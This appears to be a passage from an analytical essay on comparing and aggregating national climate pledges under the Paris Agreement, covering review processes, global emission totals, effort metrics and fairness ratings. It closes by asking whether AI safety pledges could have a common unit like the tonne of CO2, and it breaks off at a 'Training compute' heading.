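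Critics can argue that this limit removes the most useful thing an independent expert could offer. Readers who see that a UN team has reviewed a country's progress may reasonably assume that the team considered whether the progress was substantial. The government also fills in the last row of the summary itself, a "yes/no" with an explanation, and no institution certifies the answer. Reviewers should normally visit the country to review the report containing that answer, though developing countries may choose a remote review.

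The main defence of not judging whether pledges are strong enough resembles Egypt's argument in Antalya. The Parties have never agreed on each country's fair share, so if a reviewer called a pledge too weak, the government would dismiss the finding as political. Reviews also depend on cooperation, since teams visit a country only with its consent and rely on its officials for data. Officials who expected a grade would have a reason to share less. Outsiders can judge the pledges instead. Climate Action Tracker rates them without asking anyone's permission, and it can use the data that countries report.

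This defence is convincing for the level of the target but weaker for indicators. Experts wouldn't need a theory of fairness to judge whether a count of solar farms out to tender is a good measure of progress towards an emission limit. The rules require a country to choose indicators "relevant" to its pledge and explain the connection, but reviewers can't say that it chose badly. The argument that outsiders can do the judging also assumes that governments publish the figures, but a quarter of the 79 Parties left them out of the table designed for that purpose.

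In a final stage called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", other governments can ask a country questions that reviewers can't. Any Party may submit written questions, as Japan did when it asked Türkiye about the effects of its policies. The country then presents its progress at a session that observers can watch. It may reply that a question is outside the scope of the exercise, but the UNFCCC publishes the exchange either way. By November 2026, 80 Parties had taken part. Governments can't force a country to answer, and those with weak records of their own may prefer to ask gentle questions.

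If a country's reports contain "significant and persistent inconsistencies", the compliance committee can take up the matter, but only if the country agrees.

### Revising the reporting rules by 2028

The Parties have to review decision 18/CMA.1 for the first time by 2028. This review is separate from the review of the Katowice information list and accounting guidance, although the two will overlap. Governments have begun to collect material for the 18/CMA.1 review. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* compiles the views that Parties had submitted by May 2026, as a basis for a workshop.

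In a March 2026 discussion paper, C2ES urged the Parties to set a start date and a work plan, because 2028 is also when they finish the second global stocktake. It reported that some Parties found certain paragraphs ambiguous or contradictory, and that the late release of the official reporting software had delayed the first round. The rules also need updating to reflect the emissions trading details that the Parties settled in Baku in 2024.

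C2ES wants the reports to do more to hold countries to their pledges but warns against reopening old political disputes. The transparency talks have been "largely technical, facilitative, and, importantly, productive", and a fight over them could damage one of the few parts of the process that works. If the Parties fail to agree, the current rules stay in force.

A proposal to let reviewers judge targets would probably start that fight, but smaller changes might not. The Parties could require every summary to include total emissions, whatever indicator the country uses, so that the invented country's 16% increase would appear beside its 15% improvement. They could also ask each government to state the yearly rate of change it still needs to reach its target. Both figures come from data that countries with numerical emission targets already have to report.

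## Adding unlike pledges into a global total

In 2021 the Parties, who decide by consensus, asked the UN secretariat to update its synthesis of all pledges every year. The update for the 2025 conference, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), includes a global total, although China told the Antalya conference that pledges are not meant to be added up. To produce a total, analysts convert each pledge into tonnes, adjust the results to cover the same gases, sectors and year, and estimate emissions for countries that have promised nothing.

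### Converting each pledge

The IEA's *Climate Pledges Explorer* (2023), the documentation for a database covering 195 countries, sets out the agency's steps. The IEA counts only CO2 from burning fuel, a narrower scope than the UN's, but other analysts face most of the same choices.

The IEA starts with the formula for each type of pledge. If a pledge omits its base-year emissions, the IEA takes them from the country's inventory. For a baseline target, it accepts the government's forecast. If the whole target is conditional on foreign support, it uses that forecast as the unconditional limit, so the world total includes any exaggeration in full. For an intensity target, it uses the GDP growth assumed in its energy model, so the tonnage is partly an IEA forecast.

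Most pledges give one figure for all greenhouse gases, so the IEA assumes that each gas keeps its current share of each sector's emissions. It also has to separate energy emissions from those of forests and other sectors, and its method depends on what the government has published.

| What the government has published | How the IEA isolates energy emissions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Energy emissions in the target year | Uses that figure | 31 |
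| A target that excludes forests | Assumes energy keeps its share of the total | 48 |
| A target that includes forests, with details in other official documents | Uses those details | 39 |
| A target that includes forests, without such details | Subtracts a modelled estimate for forests | 11 |
| Nothing that would help to remove forests | Assumes energy keeps its share of the total, forests included | 50 |

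The method in the last row can badly underestimate the energy emissions that a pledge allows. Suppose a country emits 60 Mt of CO2 from energy, 20 Mt from clearing forests and 20 Mt from everything else, and promises to cut the total by 30%. If energy keeps its share of the total, it will emit 42 Mt in the target year. But if the government plans to stop forest clearing completely, the other sources need only fall from 80 to 70 Mt, and energy could still emit 52.5 Mt if they all fall by the same percentage. The IEA acknowledges that it may overestimate a country's ambition in this way and marks such cases in the database.

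The IEA's statistics also differ from those of governments, so the IEA applies the promised rate of change to its own base-year figure. If a government reports 100 Mt and the IEA measures 95 Mt, a 30% cut leaves 66.5 Mt instead of 70 Mt.

The UN secretariat includes forests in its total. It adjusts the sum of national figures to match the scientists' definition of human-caused emissions from land, and adds emissions from sources that no pledge covers, such as international aviation and shipping.

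Günther, Gütschow and Jeffery described an open-source alternative in *NDCmitiQ v1.0.0* (2021). If a pledge covers only some of a country's emissions, their tool applies the target to those emissions and assumes the rest follow a baseline. Because the code is public, anyone can change the assumed GDP growth and see how this affects the world total.

### From national figures to a world total

Pledges with different target years have to be converted to the same year before they can be added. In 2023 the IEA converted them all to 2030 by assuming that emissions change by the same percentage every year. If a country promises to go from 100 Mt in 2015 to 70 Mt in 2035, this method gives 76.5 Mt in 2030. Assuming that emissions fall by the same amount every year gives 77.5 Mt, so the choice of method makes little difference if the country cuts steadily.

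The assumption about missing pledges matters more. Take a country that emits 50 Mt in 2025, has no target for 2035 and has promised net zero by 2065. The IEA's method assumes that emissions keep changing as they did over the previous five years, so growth of 2% a year would bring them to 61 Mt in 2035. The UN secretariat makes one estimate in which emissions stay constant after a country's last target, which would give 50 Mt, and another in which they move towards its long-term target, which would give about 38 Mt. It found that the two give similar global totals, but one country's figure can change a great deal.

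Analysts usually publish one total with the conditional parts of pledges and one without. The table below adds up the pledges of five invented countries, including the one with the intensity target.

| Pledge | Lowest estimate for 2035 | Highest estimate for 2035 | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below 200 Mt | 140 Mt | 140 Mt | None |
| One third less per unit of GDP | 104 Mt | 139 Mt | GDP grows by 3% or 5% a year |
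| 10% below a forecast of 100 Mt, or 25% with support | 75 Mt | 90 Mt | Support arrives or doesn't |
| 80 Mt in 2030, nothing for 2035 | 70 Mt | 80 Mt | Cuts continue or stop |
| No pledge, 50 Mt in 2025 | 50 Mt | 61 Mt | Emissions stay flat or grow by 2% a year |
| Total | 439 Mt | 510 Mt | |

The total has a range of 71 Mt, and uncertainty about GDP growth in one country accounts for 35 Mt of it. Adding up all the lowest and all the highest estimates assumes that every uncertainty goes the same way. If the four uncertainties were unrelated, the combined range would be √(35² + 15² + 10² + 11²), or about 41 Mt. They are partly related, because a global boom raises GDP in many countries together, and donors who fail to deliver funding to one country may well fail others. Two teams that treat these relationships differently can therefore publish ranges of very different widths without disagreeing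 about any single pledge.

### How much each assumption matters

*Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties* (Rogelj, Fricko and colleagues, 2017) examined the possible readings of the first round of pledges and found that they allowed global emissions of 47 to 63 Gt CO2e in 2030, with a median of 52 Gt. *Impacts of nationally determined contributions on 2030 global greenhouse gas emissions* (Benveniste, Boucher and colleagues, 2018) estimated 56.8 to 66.5 Gt with 90% confidence. Both teams interpreted largely the same documents, but the second range lies entirely above the first team's median.

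Part of the range that Rogelj and colleagues found came from an accounting question that governments could settle easily. China, for example, promises a share of energy from non-fossil sources. Suppose a country uses 80 units of fossil energy and wants non-fossil sources to provide 20% of the total, or 20 units. If statisticians count solar power as the electricity it produces, the country needs 20 units of solar electricity. If they count it as the coal a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, often about 2.6 times as much energy, the country needs fewer than 8. Rogelj and colleagues estimated that clearer energy accounting rules would reduce the overall uncertainty by about 10 percentage points. Much of the rest depended on political choices about how to express a pledge.

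Günther and colleagues estimated emissions of 48.9–56.1 Gt in 2030 from pledges submitted by April 2020, excluding the United States, forests and international transport. They found that the largest sources of uncertainty were conditionality and assumptions about economic growth.

Governments have since replaced most of those pledges. The UNFCCC update of November 2025 gives a range of 45.8–52.0 Gt for 2035 but does not show how much each cause contributes to it. Estimates for particular pledges give some idea of which causes matter now.

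| Assumption | Example | Effect in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside support | 113 Parties meet the conditional parts of their pledges, or don't | 1.3 Gt |
| Starting level | Two estimates of the emissions peak from which China will cut | About 1 Gt |
| GDP growth | India's economy grows one percentage point a year more slowly than assumed | 0.7 Gt |
| National forecast | Saudi Arabia's unpublished baseline | About 0.2 Gt |

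These amounts can't be added up into a full range, since most describe one country. But they suggest that business-as-usual forecasts now have a fairly small effect on the world total, because the countries that still use them emit much less than China or India.

Forests also have a large effect on the projected global cut. In the November 2025 update, projected global emissions in 2035 are 12% below the 2019 level when land use is included and 7% below when it is not. Those percentages imply a fall of about 6.7 Gt in total emissions but only 3.7 Gt outside land use. More than 40% of the projected cut would therefore have to come from less deforestation and more absorption by forests.

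### From 10% to 6% in a year

The UN published several figures in the autumn of 2025, and journalists have often compared the wrong ones. In UNFCCC's October synthesis, the 64 Parties with new pledges would cut their combined emissions by 17% between 2019 and 2035, but they produced only about 30% of the world's emissions. The secretariat then added targets that governments had announced but not yet submitted, which suggested a global cut of around 10% (COP30, 2025). The November update raised this to 12%, with a range of 7–18%.

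In October 2026 the estimate was 6%, or 9% if countries also meet the conditional parts of their pledges. Hürriyet Daily News attributed the fall from the earlier 10% to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to the UN receiving many pledges that it previously had to model. The article did not say how much each contributed, but a rough calculation is possible.

The United States had pledged to cut its net emissions to 61–66% below the 2005 level by 2035. Since it emitted about 6.6 Gt in 2005, that would have left roughly 2.4 Gt. Without the pledge, analysts have to assume another figure for US emissions. If they assume 4.5–5.5 Gt, which ranges from a modest decline to roughly the recent level, the world total rises by 2–3 Gt, or about 4 to 5.5 percentage points, which could by itself explain the whole fall from 10% to 6%.

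The 12% in the November update is probably the better comparison, because that update was more complete. (The October 2026 figure presumably includes forests, because reports compare it with a required cut of about 60% that includes them.) On that comparison, the fall is six points, or a little over 3 Gt, so the United States probably accounts for most of it but not all.

India shows how much a real pledge can differ from a modelled one. Climate Action Tracker estimated that India's old target allowed 4.8 Gt in 2030 and that its new one allows 6.3 Gt in 2035. If the UN had held India at its 2030 limit until the new pledge arrived, that pledge would have added 1.5 Gt, or nearly three percentage points. This increase and the effect of the US withdrawal add up to more than the total fall, so other countries' pledges may have been stricter than the UN had assumed. The UN may also have used a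 lower figure for India, since its estimate depends on GDP growth.

The new estimate of 6% is just below the 7–18% range from eleven months earlier. That range accounted for different readings of the pledges but not for a large emitter withdrawing its pledge.

Removing the United States also complicates the IEA's comparison between rounds. Under the new pledges, IEA analysts expect CO2 from energy to rise by 0.4% a year from 2024 to 2035, or fall by 0.3% a year if countries meet the conditional parts. The previous round implied a fall of about 1% a year until 2030, but the United States still had a pledge then. Some of the apparent weakening therefore comes from losing the US pledge, and the rest of the world may not have lowered its ambition.

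### Why UNEP and Climate Action Tracker get different results

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly *Emissions Gap Report* compares pledges with what the temperature goals require. According to its 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), full implementation of the new pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035. The secretariat's estimate of 6–9% is measured from 2019, so UNEP's higher figure is not necessarily more optimistic.

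| | Base year | Cut by 2035 | Base-year emissions | Emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN secretariat | 2019 | 6–9% | About 55.6 Gt | 50.6–52.3 Gt |
| UNEP | 2025 | 11–15% | 58.4 Gt | 49.6–52.0 Gt |

The secretariat's 2019 figure here is the one implied by its November 2025 update. The two estimates are almost the same in tonnes. Emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2019, so the same limit looks like a larger cut when measured from 2025.

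The two organisations' estimates were also closer in 2025 than their headlines suggested. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025) reported UNEP's estimate of a 15% cut from 2019 levels with full implementation. The secretariat's 12% was an average of cases with and without the pledges' conditional parts.

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker both translate pledges into warming by 2100, which requires assumptions about the 65 years after the pledges end. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.6°C if countries meet only their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C if they also meet long-term targets that they have submitted or made binding. Assumptions about the years after 2035 therefore change the estimate by half a degree, several times the effect of any change in the pledges over the past year.

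*UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that UNEP's estimate is also 2.6°C. The match is partly a coincidence. UNEP normally quotes the warming that the world has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker quotes a median, which the world has an even chance of exceeding. UNEP's method therefore gives a higher number for the same emissions path.

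The two also treat weak pledges differently from a literal total, which adds up the emissions that governments' targets allow. If a country's target allows more emissions than its existing policies would produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the lower figure. For India, this replaces 6.3 Gt with about 4.9–5.5 Gt, which lowers the estimate of world emissions in 2035 by about 2%. Climate Action Tracker's total is a better guide to what countries will emit if they keep their promises, but it hides how little some of those promises require.

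Climate Action Tracker's near-term estimate did not change in 2026, while UNEP's rose by 0.1°C. UNEP attributed the increase to the US withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions. Climate Action Tracker had already removed the US pledge a year earlier and put the effect at 0.06–0.07°C. UNEP's lead author told Borenstein that the effect would probably be a tenth of a degree. The agreement between these two estimates of the US effect is weak confirmation, because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data.

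### What a total with a wide range is good for

The total is accurate enough to show that pledges fall far short of the Paris temperature goals. UNEP calculates that emissions need to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot, but the pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. No plausible assumption about India's growth or the world's forests would close that gap.

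The global total is much less useful for judging whether pledges improved in the past year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered projected warming under the pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP also revises its estimates of past emissions. It put 2024 emissions at 57.7 Gt in one report and about 58.5 Gt in the next, a revision several times larger than the estimated change in emissions from 2024 to 2025.

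Whether emissions rise or fall can depend on an assumption. Under the IEA's two growth rates, CO2 from energy in 2035 would be either about 4% above the 2024 level or 3% below it. Which is closer depends largely on whether rich countries pay for the conditional parts of pledges. Governments still have to make that decision, so better modelling would not settle the question, and a single central estimate would hide how much depends on their choice.

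The UN also uses the total to argue that the Paris Agreement works. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), who heads the UN's climate secretariat, compared about 2.6°C of warming under current pledges with "well over" 4°C without UN climate cooperation. The 4°C figure is a global business-as-usual forecast, and is open to the same doubts as a national one. For example, the secretariat's November 2025 update compared its 12% cut with a rise of 20–48% expected before Paris. The secretariat took that range from the three highest of a standard set of scenarios, all with little or no climate policy. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted. Climate policy contributed to this, but so did cheaper solar panels, and comparing two totals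 can't separate their effects.

Another weakness of the "emissions gap" is that it changes when analysts redefine the goal. In 2026 UNEP concluded that countries could no longer keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, and adopted a new benchmark that allows a peak of 1.7–1.8°C. The gap in 2035 is 16 Gt against the new benchmark and would have been 25 Gt against the old one. UNEP published both figures, so readers can see that the smaller gap comes from a later start and a higher peak. Analysts could allow the same kind of comparison whenever they change a method by also applying the new one to last year's pledges.

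## Measuring which country is making the greater effort

A global total counts every tonne equally, however hard it was to avoid. One country can cut 10 Mt by closing coal plants that were losing money, while another has to rebuild its steel industry to cut the same amount. Equal percentage cuts can be just as misleading. Suppose two countries each emit 100 Mt and promise to get down to 80 Mt. One has a shrinking population and would have reached 85 Mt anyway, so its pledge requires a cut of only 5 Mt. The other's emissions would have grown to 110 Mt, so it has to cut 30 Mt.

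*Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts* (Aldy and Pizer, 2016) defines effort as a departure from what a country would otherwise have done, made in order to reduce emissions. Analysts can't observe this directly, so they rely on substitute measures.

### Seven measures applied to two countries

The invented country's emissions will rise from 100 to 120 Mt between 2020 and 2035, while a richer country promises to cut its emissions from 100 to 80 Mt. An independent forecaster expects that without the pledges, the invented country would emit 150 Mt in 2035 and the richer one 90 Mt. The invented country will have 40 million people and a GDP of $300 billion in 2035, after growing by 4% a year. The richer one will have 10 million people and a GDP of $600 billion, after growing by 1% a year.

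| Measure | Invented country | Richer country | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions since 2020 | 20% rise | 20% cut | Richer |
| Cut below an independent forecast | 20% | 11% | Invented |
| Emissions per person | 3 tonnes | 8 tonnes | Invented |
| Fall in emissions per unit of GDP | 33% | 31% | Invented, narrowly |
| Cost of the last tonne avoided (assumed) | $20 | $100 | Richer |
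| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.10% | 0.08% | Invented, narrowly |
| Emissions against a fair share of 4 tonnes per person | 25% below | 100% above | Invented |

The total cost is calculated by assuming that the cost per tonne rises steadily from zero, so the average tonne costs half as much as the last one.

Comparing a country's emissions with those of a past year requires only two emissions inventories, but it overstates the effort of countries whose economies have shrunk or whose populations barely grow. By Aldy and Pizer's figures, Russia's emissions in 2012 were 32% below their 1990 level, because of the Soviet collapse, but 12% above their 1997 level.

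Comparing a pledge with an independent forecast measures effort better because the forecast tries to remove such trends, but the result depends on a model. If the modeller overestimates a country's growth, the country seems to be making more effort than it is. If the forecast already includes existing policies, countries that acted early look worse. Forecasts made in 2000 for emissions in 2010 were wrong for China, India, Brazil and the United States, even though none of them adopted significant climate policies in between.

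Calculating emissions per person requires only an emissions inventory and a population count. The measure makes poor countries look better because their people can't afford to burn much fuel, and it reflects a country's situation more than its government's actions.

Measuring effort by emissions per unit of GDP favors fast-growing economies, which tend to become more efficient anyway. Comparing levels between countries also requires an exchange rate. At market rates, India emitted more than three times as much fossil CO2 per dollar of GDP as the United States in 2012, but slightly less after adjusting for local prices.

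Marginal cost is the cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions. Where a government taxes carbon or sells permits, analysts can use the price to measure it. But this makes governments that tax look better than those that regulate, and the price may cover only some emissions. Norway's 2009 carbon tax, for example, was $58 a tonne for petrol but exempted coal. For other policies, analysts divide the estimated cost by the estimated tonnes avoided. On this measure, Germany's solar subsidies cost more than €500 a tonne around 2010, compared with €62 for wind, so a country can appear to be making a great effort because it chose an expensive way to cut emissions.

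Total cost as a share of GDP is the measure closest to what economists mean by effort. Estimating it requires a model of the whole economy, and a country that cuts emissions wastefully also scores higher on it. Ending fuel subsidies may make an economy grow faster, so a reform like the one Egypt promised could count as negative effort, even though it is politically very hard.

Calculating a country's fair share requires a global emissions budget and a rule for dividing it, and the choice of rule determines which countries compare well. A rule of equal emissions per person favours populous poor countries. If the rule were an equal 20% cut from 2020, the richer country would make exactly the required cut and the invented country would exceed it by half.

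### How Aldy and Pizer scored the measures

Aldy and Pizer proposed four criteria for a good measure. It should be comprehensive, capturing all of a country's climate policies and nothing else; measurable from things people can observe; replicable by other analysts; and universal enough to apply to most countries.

None of the measures did well on all four criteria. Emissions are easy to measure, and data are available for almost every country, but emissions depend on much besides policy. Reductions below a forecast and total costs are the most comprehensive measures, but models give different estimates of them and cover few countries.

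Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto (2016), in *Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries*, then applied several measures to the pledges governments made before the Paris conference. They left out emissions per person, which they regard as an ethical basis for sharing the work. Their estimates come from a single energy model. The first two and last two rows of the table are for 2025 for the United States and 2030 for the others.

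| Measure | United States | European Union | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 1990 | −15% | −40% | −28% |
| Change from 2005 | −27% | −35% | +14% |
| Change from the forecast for 2030 | −36% | −42% | −6% |
| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of GDP, 2015–2025 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Cost of the last tonne | $64 | $166 | $3 |
| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | About 0 |

The EU's cut from 1990 is far larger than the American one, but the United States ranks ahead of the EU on emissions per unit of GDP, mostly because of faster economic growth. The model's assumed growth rates are 2.4% a year for the United States and 1.2% for the EU, a difference as large as the gap between their intensity figures. Extending the period to 2030 nearly closes that gap, to 3.5% against 3.4%.

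Russia leads on intensity and beats the United States on the 1990 comparison, yet the model found that its pledge would cost almost nothing.

A ranking can also reverse when analysts use the same measure but a different model. Aldy, Pizer and colleagues (2016) ran the pledges through four models in *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement*. In one model, cutting the last tonne of emissions cost Japan $283 and the United States $109, although the United States made the larger cut relative to its forecast emissions (35% against 20%). In another, it cost Japan $91 and the United States $100. Estimates of the total cost to China ranged from a gain of 0.2% of GDP to a loss of 1.6%. The model with the highest estimate put China's cost, as a share of GDP, at more than twice that of the United States.

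Some findings were more robust. Richer countries had generally promised larger cuts below their forecasts, at a higher cost per tonne. A country with 1% more income per person had a marginal cost about 1.1% higher. Total cost had no statistically significant link with income, partly because a given carbon price does more damage to economies that use a lot of fossil fuel.

### Restating every pledge against 2015

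A simpler approach ignores costs and puts all pledges in the same form. *Normalisation of Paris agreement NDCs to enhance transparency and ambition* (King and van den Bergh, 2019) converted each first-round pledge into the change in emissions it implied between 2015 and 2030, assuming that poorer countries received the support they had asked for.

Australia's pledge to cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels looked similar to Russia's pledge of 25% below 1990 levels. Measured against 2015, Australia's emissions would fall by about 10%, while Russia's could rise by 12%. Pakistan pledged 20% below its forecast, which would let its emissions rise by 173%. The researchers contrasted this with an 11% fall for Mexico, which they attributed to its 22% pledge, but the figure matches its conditional 36% pledge. Under the 22% pledge, Mexico could emit about 7% more than in 2015, still a far smaller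 increase than Pakistan's.

They also compared the forms of pledge. India affected the results so much that the last column here shows the calculation repeated without India, using their regional totals.

| Form of pledge | Change in emissions, 2015–2030 | Without India |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | −16% | −16% |
| Baseline | +34% | +34% |
| Intensity | +61% | +25% |
| No emission target | +29% | +29% |

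King and van den Bergh concluded that intensity targets performed worst, but these targets come second when India is excluded. The estimate for India is also doubtful, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because their data show a large drop in its land-use emissions just after the 2005 base year. They put India's 2030 emissions at 8.5–9.4 Gt, far above other estimates. The last row isn't really a result about pledges, since it extends recent trends for countries that had set no limit.

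Absolute targets still come out much stricter. Rich countries with slow growth tend to choose them, so their form may not be the reason. The researchers tried to allow for this by grouping countries by emissions per person, and absolute targets still tended to be stricter, but this grouping does not remove differences in growth.

King and van den Bergh proposed that governments restate their pledges against a common recent year, or that the UN do it for them. They suggested that Russia might have promised more if it could not have presented an increase as a 25% cut. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from general psychology rather than from anything Russian officials did. Restating pledges would be worth doing just to remove misleading wording. But it still compares every country with a past year, so it makes the invented country's 30 Mt of reductions look like a failure.

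### How Climate Action Tracker rates countries

Each government chooses its own standard of fairness, but Climate Action Tracker applies the same two standards to every country (*CAT rating methodology*, 2021).

One standard is a "modelled domestic pathway". Analysts take global scenarios that limit warming at the lowest total cost and divide the emissions among countries, mainly using GDP. The pathway is an estimate of what emissions inside a country's borders should be, whoever pays to reduce them.

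A country's pledge can also be compared with its fair share, an estimate of what the country owes from its own resources. Analysts start from more than 40 studies, sorted into seven categories. Some studies divide emissions by historical responsibility or ability to pay, others by equal emissions per person or equal cost. The analysts give each category the same weight and drop the most extreme 5% at each end, which leaves a range for each country.

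They then look for the position within these ranges that would keep warming below a given level if every country adopted it. Suppose a country's range for 2030 runs from 40 to 140 Mt, and warming would stay below 2°C if every country were a fifth of the way up its own range. That country's 2°C limit is then 60 Mt.

Analysts rate each comparison on a five-step scale from "critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". They compare a country's targets with both standards and its policies with whichever standard is easier to meet. For richer countries, they also rate the money they give to other countries. They then average the ratings and use the lower one when the average falls between two.

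In 2021, Ethiopia's policies and unconditional target both got the top rating because, on most views of fairness, it owed no cuts. Its conditional target was rated "highly insufficient" against the domestic pathway. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, its two targets average 3.5. Averaging that with the 5 for policies gives 4.25, which rounds down to "almost sufficient". Japan's target was "almost sufficient" as a domestic goal but "insufficient" as a fair share. With weak policies and very little climate finance, it was rated "insufficient" overall.

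The main objection is to the fair-share range. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021) argue that sharing effort is "irreducibly normative", yet some influential studies present their indicators as neutral. Many studies do not state their ethical principles, and some label methods that favour rich countries as equitable. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Dooley, Holz and colleagues also warn against ad hoc combinations of equity principles.

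The warning applies to an average of seven categories. Ability to pay is part of three of them, so weighting the categories equally counts it more than once. Someone who thinks only historical responsibility matters has no reason to accept the result.

Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort*, an older guide to its method, says that the tracker builds a range from the literature "instead of deciding what is fair". This works well for a target outside the whole range, since hardly any published view of fairness would support such a target. It works less well inside the range, because the rating there depends on the weights and on the decision to hold every country to the same relative position, which are ethical choices even if a formula applies them.

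A more open approach is to show how much each choice affects the resulting targets. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025) does this for three dimensions of the calculation and compares the targets with countries' pledges and with least-cost emissions.

The temperature benchmark can change too. In the 2021 method, the top category corresponded to warming that stays below 1.6°C throughout the century. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker adopted "Paris-aligned pathways", in which warming peaks at around 1.7°C and later falls below 1.5°C. If it rates countries against these pathways, a country's rating could change even if its pledge does not.

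### One measure or a published set

Since every measure favours some countries, Aldy and Pizer recommend publishing several together, just as economists judge an economy by its GDP, unemployment and interest rates. C2ES's *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009) had already described the available combinations as a "potpourri of metrics", each with a different slant.

Each government is likely to quote the measure that makes it look best. Before Paris, the EU could have cited its emissions cut from 1990 levels, the United States its emissions intensity, and Japan its cost per tonne of emissions cut, and all three could have claimed to lead.

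Governments already pick flattering figures by choosing the form and base year of their pledges. A published set of measures, all calculated in the same way, would at least show the unflattering figures too. Russia does well on measures that economic change can improve and badly on those designed to remove the effect of such change. Counting the measures on which a country does well would hide this pattern, so the set needs an explanation of what moves each figure. Someone also has to choose the measures before seeing the pledges, or the dispute will shift to which ones to include.

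Combining the measures into a single score makes selective quoting harder but hides how each measure is weighted. *Climate Change Performance Index 2026* (Burck, Uhlich and colleagues) ranks 63 countries and the EU on emissions, renewable energy, energy use and climate policy. Morocco came sixth, which NewClimate Institute's *Climate ranking shows progress* attributes to its public transport investment, its 2035 target and its very low emissions per person. Those low emissions are due in large part to Morocco's low income, and the overall rank doesn't separate the effect of income from the effect of policy.

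Aldy and Pizer would let governments choose their pledges freely but legally require them to supply the data for comparing those pledges. They point to the International Monetary Fund, whose staff regularly review members' economic policies. Given the resistance to comparison at Antalya, independent researchers are more likely to compare pledges for now.

### Does comparison change what governments pledge?

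Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019), in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, describe several ways openness could lead to stronger pledges. They doubted that the Paris system would produce the comparable, complete and timely information these depend on. The late pledges and blank tables of the past two years support that doubt.

The 2035 round gives only indirect evidence of whether public ratings raise ambition. Governments wrote their pledges after more than a decade of ratings, and Climate Action Tracker found that the round did not meaningfully improve the outlook for warming. Climate Action Tracker's *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany* (2026) reported few better ratings among the major emitters it had reassessed, and a lower one for Brazil. So ratings have not been enough to produce a general increase in ambition.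 But there is no similar group of unrated countries for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the pledges would have been weaker without ratings.

Governments have sometimes made their pledges explicitly conditional on comparable effort by other countries. In 2009 the EU offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable commitments, and Japan made a similar offer. The EU never adopted the higher target. As Aldy and colleagues recount, countries disagreed about how to measure comparable effort and whether to include China and India, so they had no agreed way to decide whether others had met the condition.

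## What the tonne of CO2 does and whether AI safety has a counterpart

Analysts who disagree about which country is trying hardest can still agree on how to convert most pledges into tonnes of CO2. They need this conversion to add pledges together or restate them against a common year. Doing the same with national AI safety pledges also requires a common unit.

### Why the tonne works

Statisticians can estimate emissions in tonnes by agreed methods, so two teams with the same coal figures and the same emission factors will get the same answer. Tonnes also add up across countries. If one country emits 100 Mt and another emits 50 Mt, together they emit 150 Mt.

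A tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. This isn't true of most pollution. Soot mainly harms people who live near the chimney, so a world total for soot would be a poor guide to anyone's health.

The tonne also tracks the harm that matters, because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 Gt.

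Finally, CO2 does not respond to being measured. A coal plant releases as much CO2 on the day an inspector visits as on any other day. But a machine can be designed to behave differently during a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and limit their nitrogen oxide emissions only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. National CO2 figures largely avoid this problem because statisticians calculate them from the amount of fuel people burn.

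The tonne has faults too. Converting methane to CO2-equivalent with a single factor understates its warming over 20 years and overstates it over several centuries. Estimates also vary in quality. In 2022 the IPCC put the uncertainty in global emissions at about 8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, 30% for methane and 70% for CO2 from land use. Governments also react to being measured, even though the gas doesn't, for example by picking a base year that makes their pledge look better. Analysts can still use the tonne because they know roughly how large these faults are and can redo a calculation with a different factor.

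### Seven candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Unit | Agreed method | Adds up | Same harm anywhere | Tracks the harm | Unaffected by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of CO2 | Yes, except for land | Yes | Yes | Closely | Yes |
| Training compute | Mostly | Yes | No | Weakly | Mostly |
| Models above a threshold | Partly | Yes | No | Weakly | Partly |
| Test scores | No | No | No | Partly | No |
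| Length of task | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Safety spending or staff | Partly | Yes | No | Weakly | Partly |
| Recorded incidents | No | Only with a shared definition | No | Partly | No |
| Probability of catastrophe | No | Nearly | Yes | By definition | Nothing to measure directly |

### Training compute

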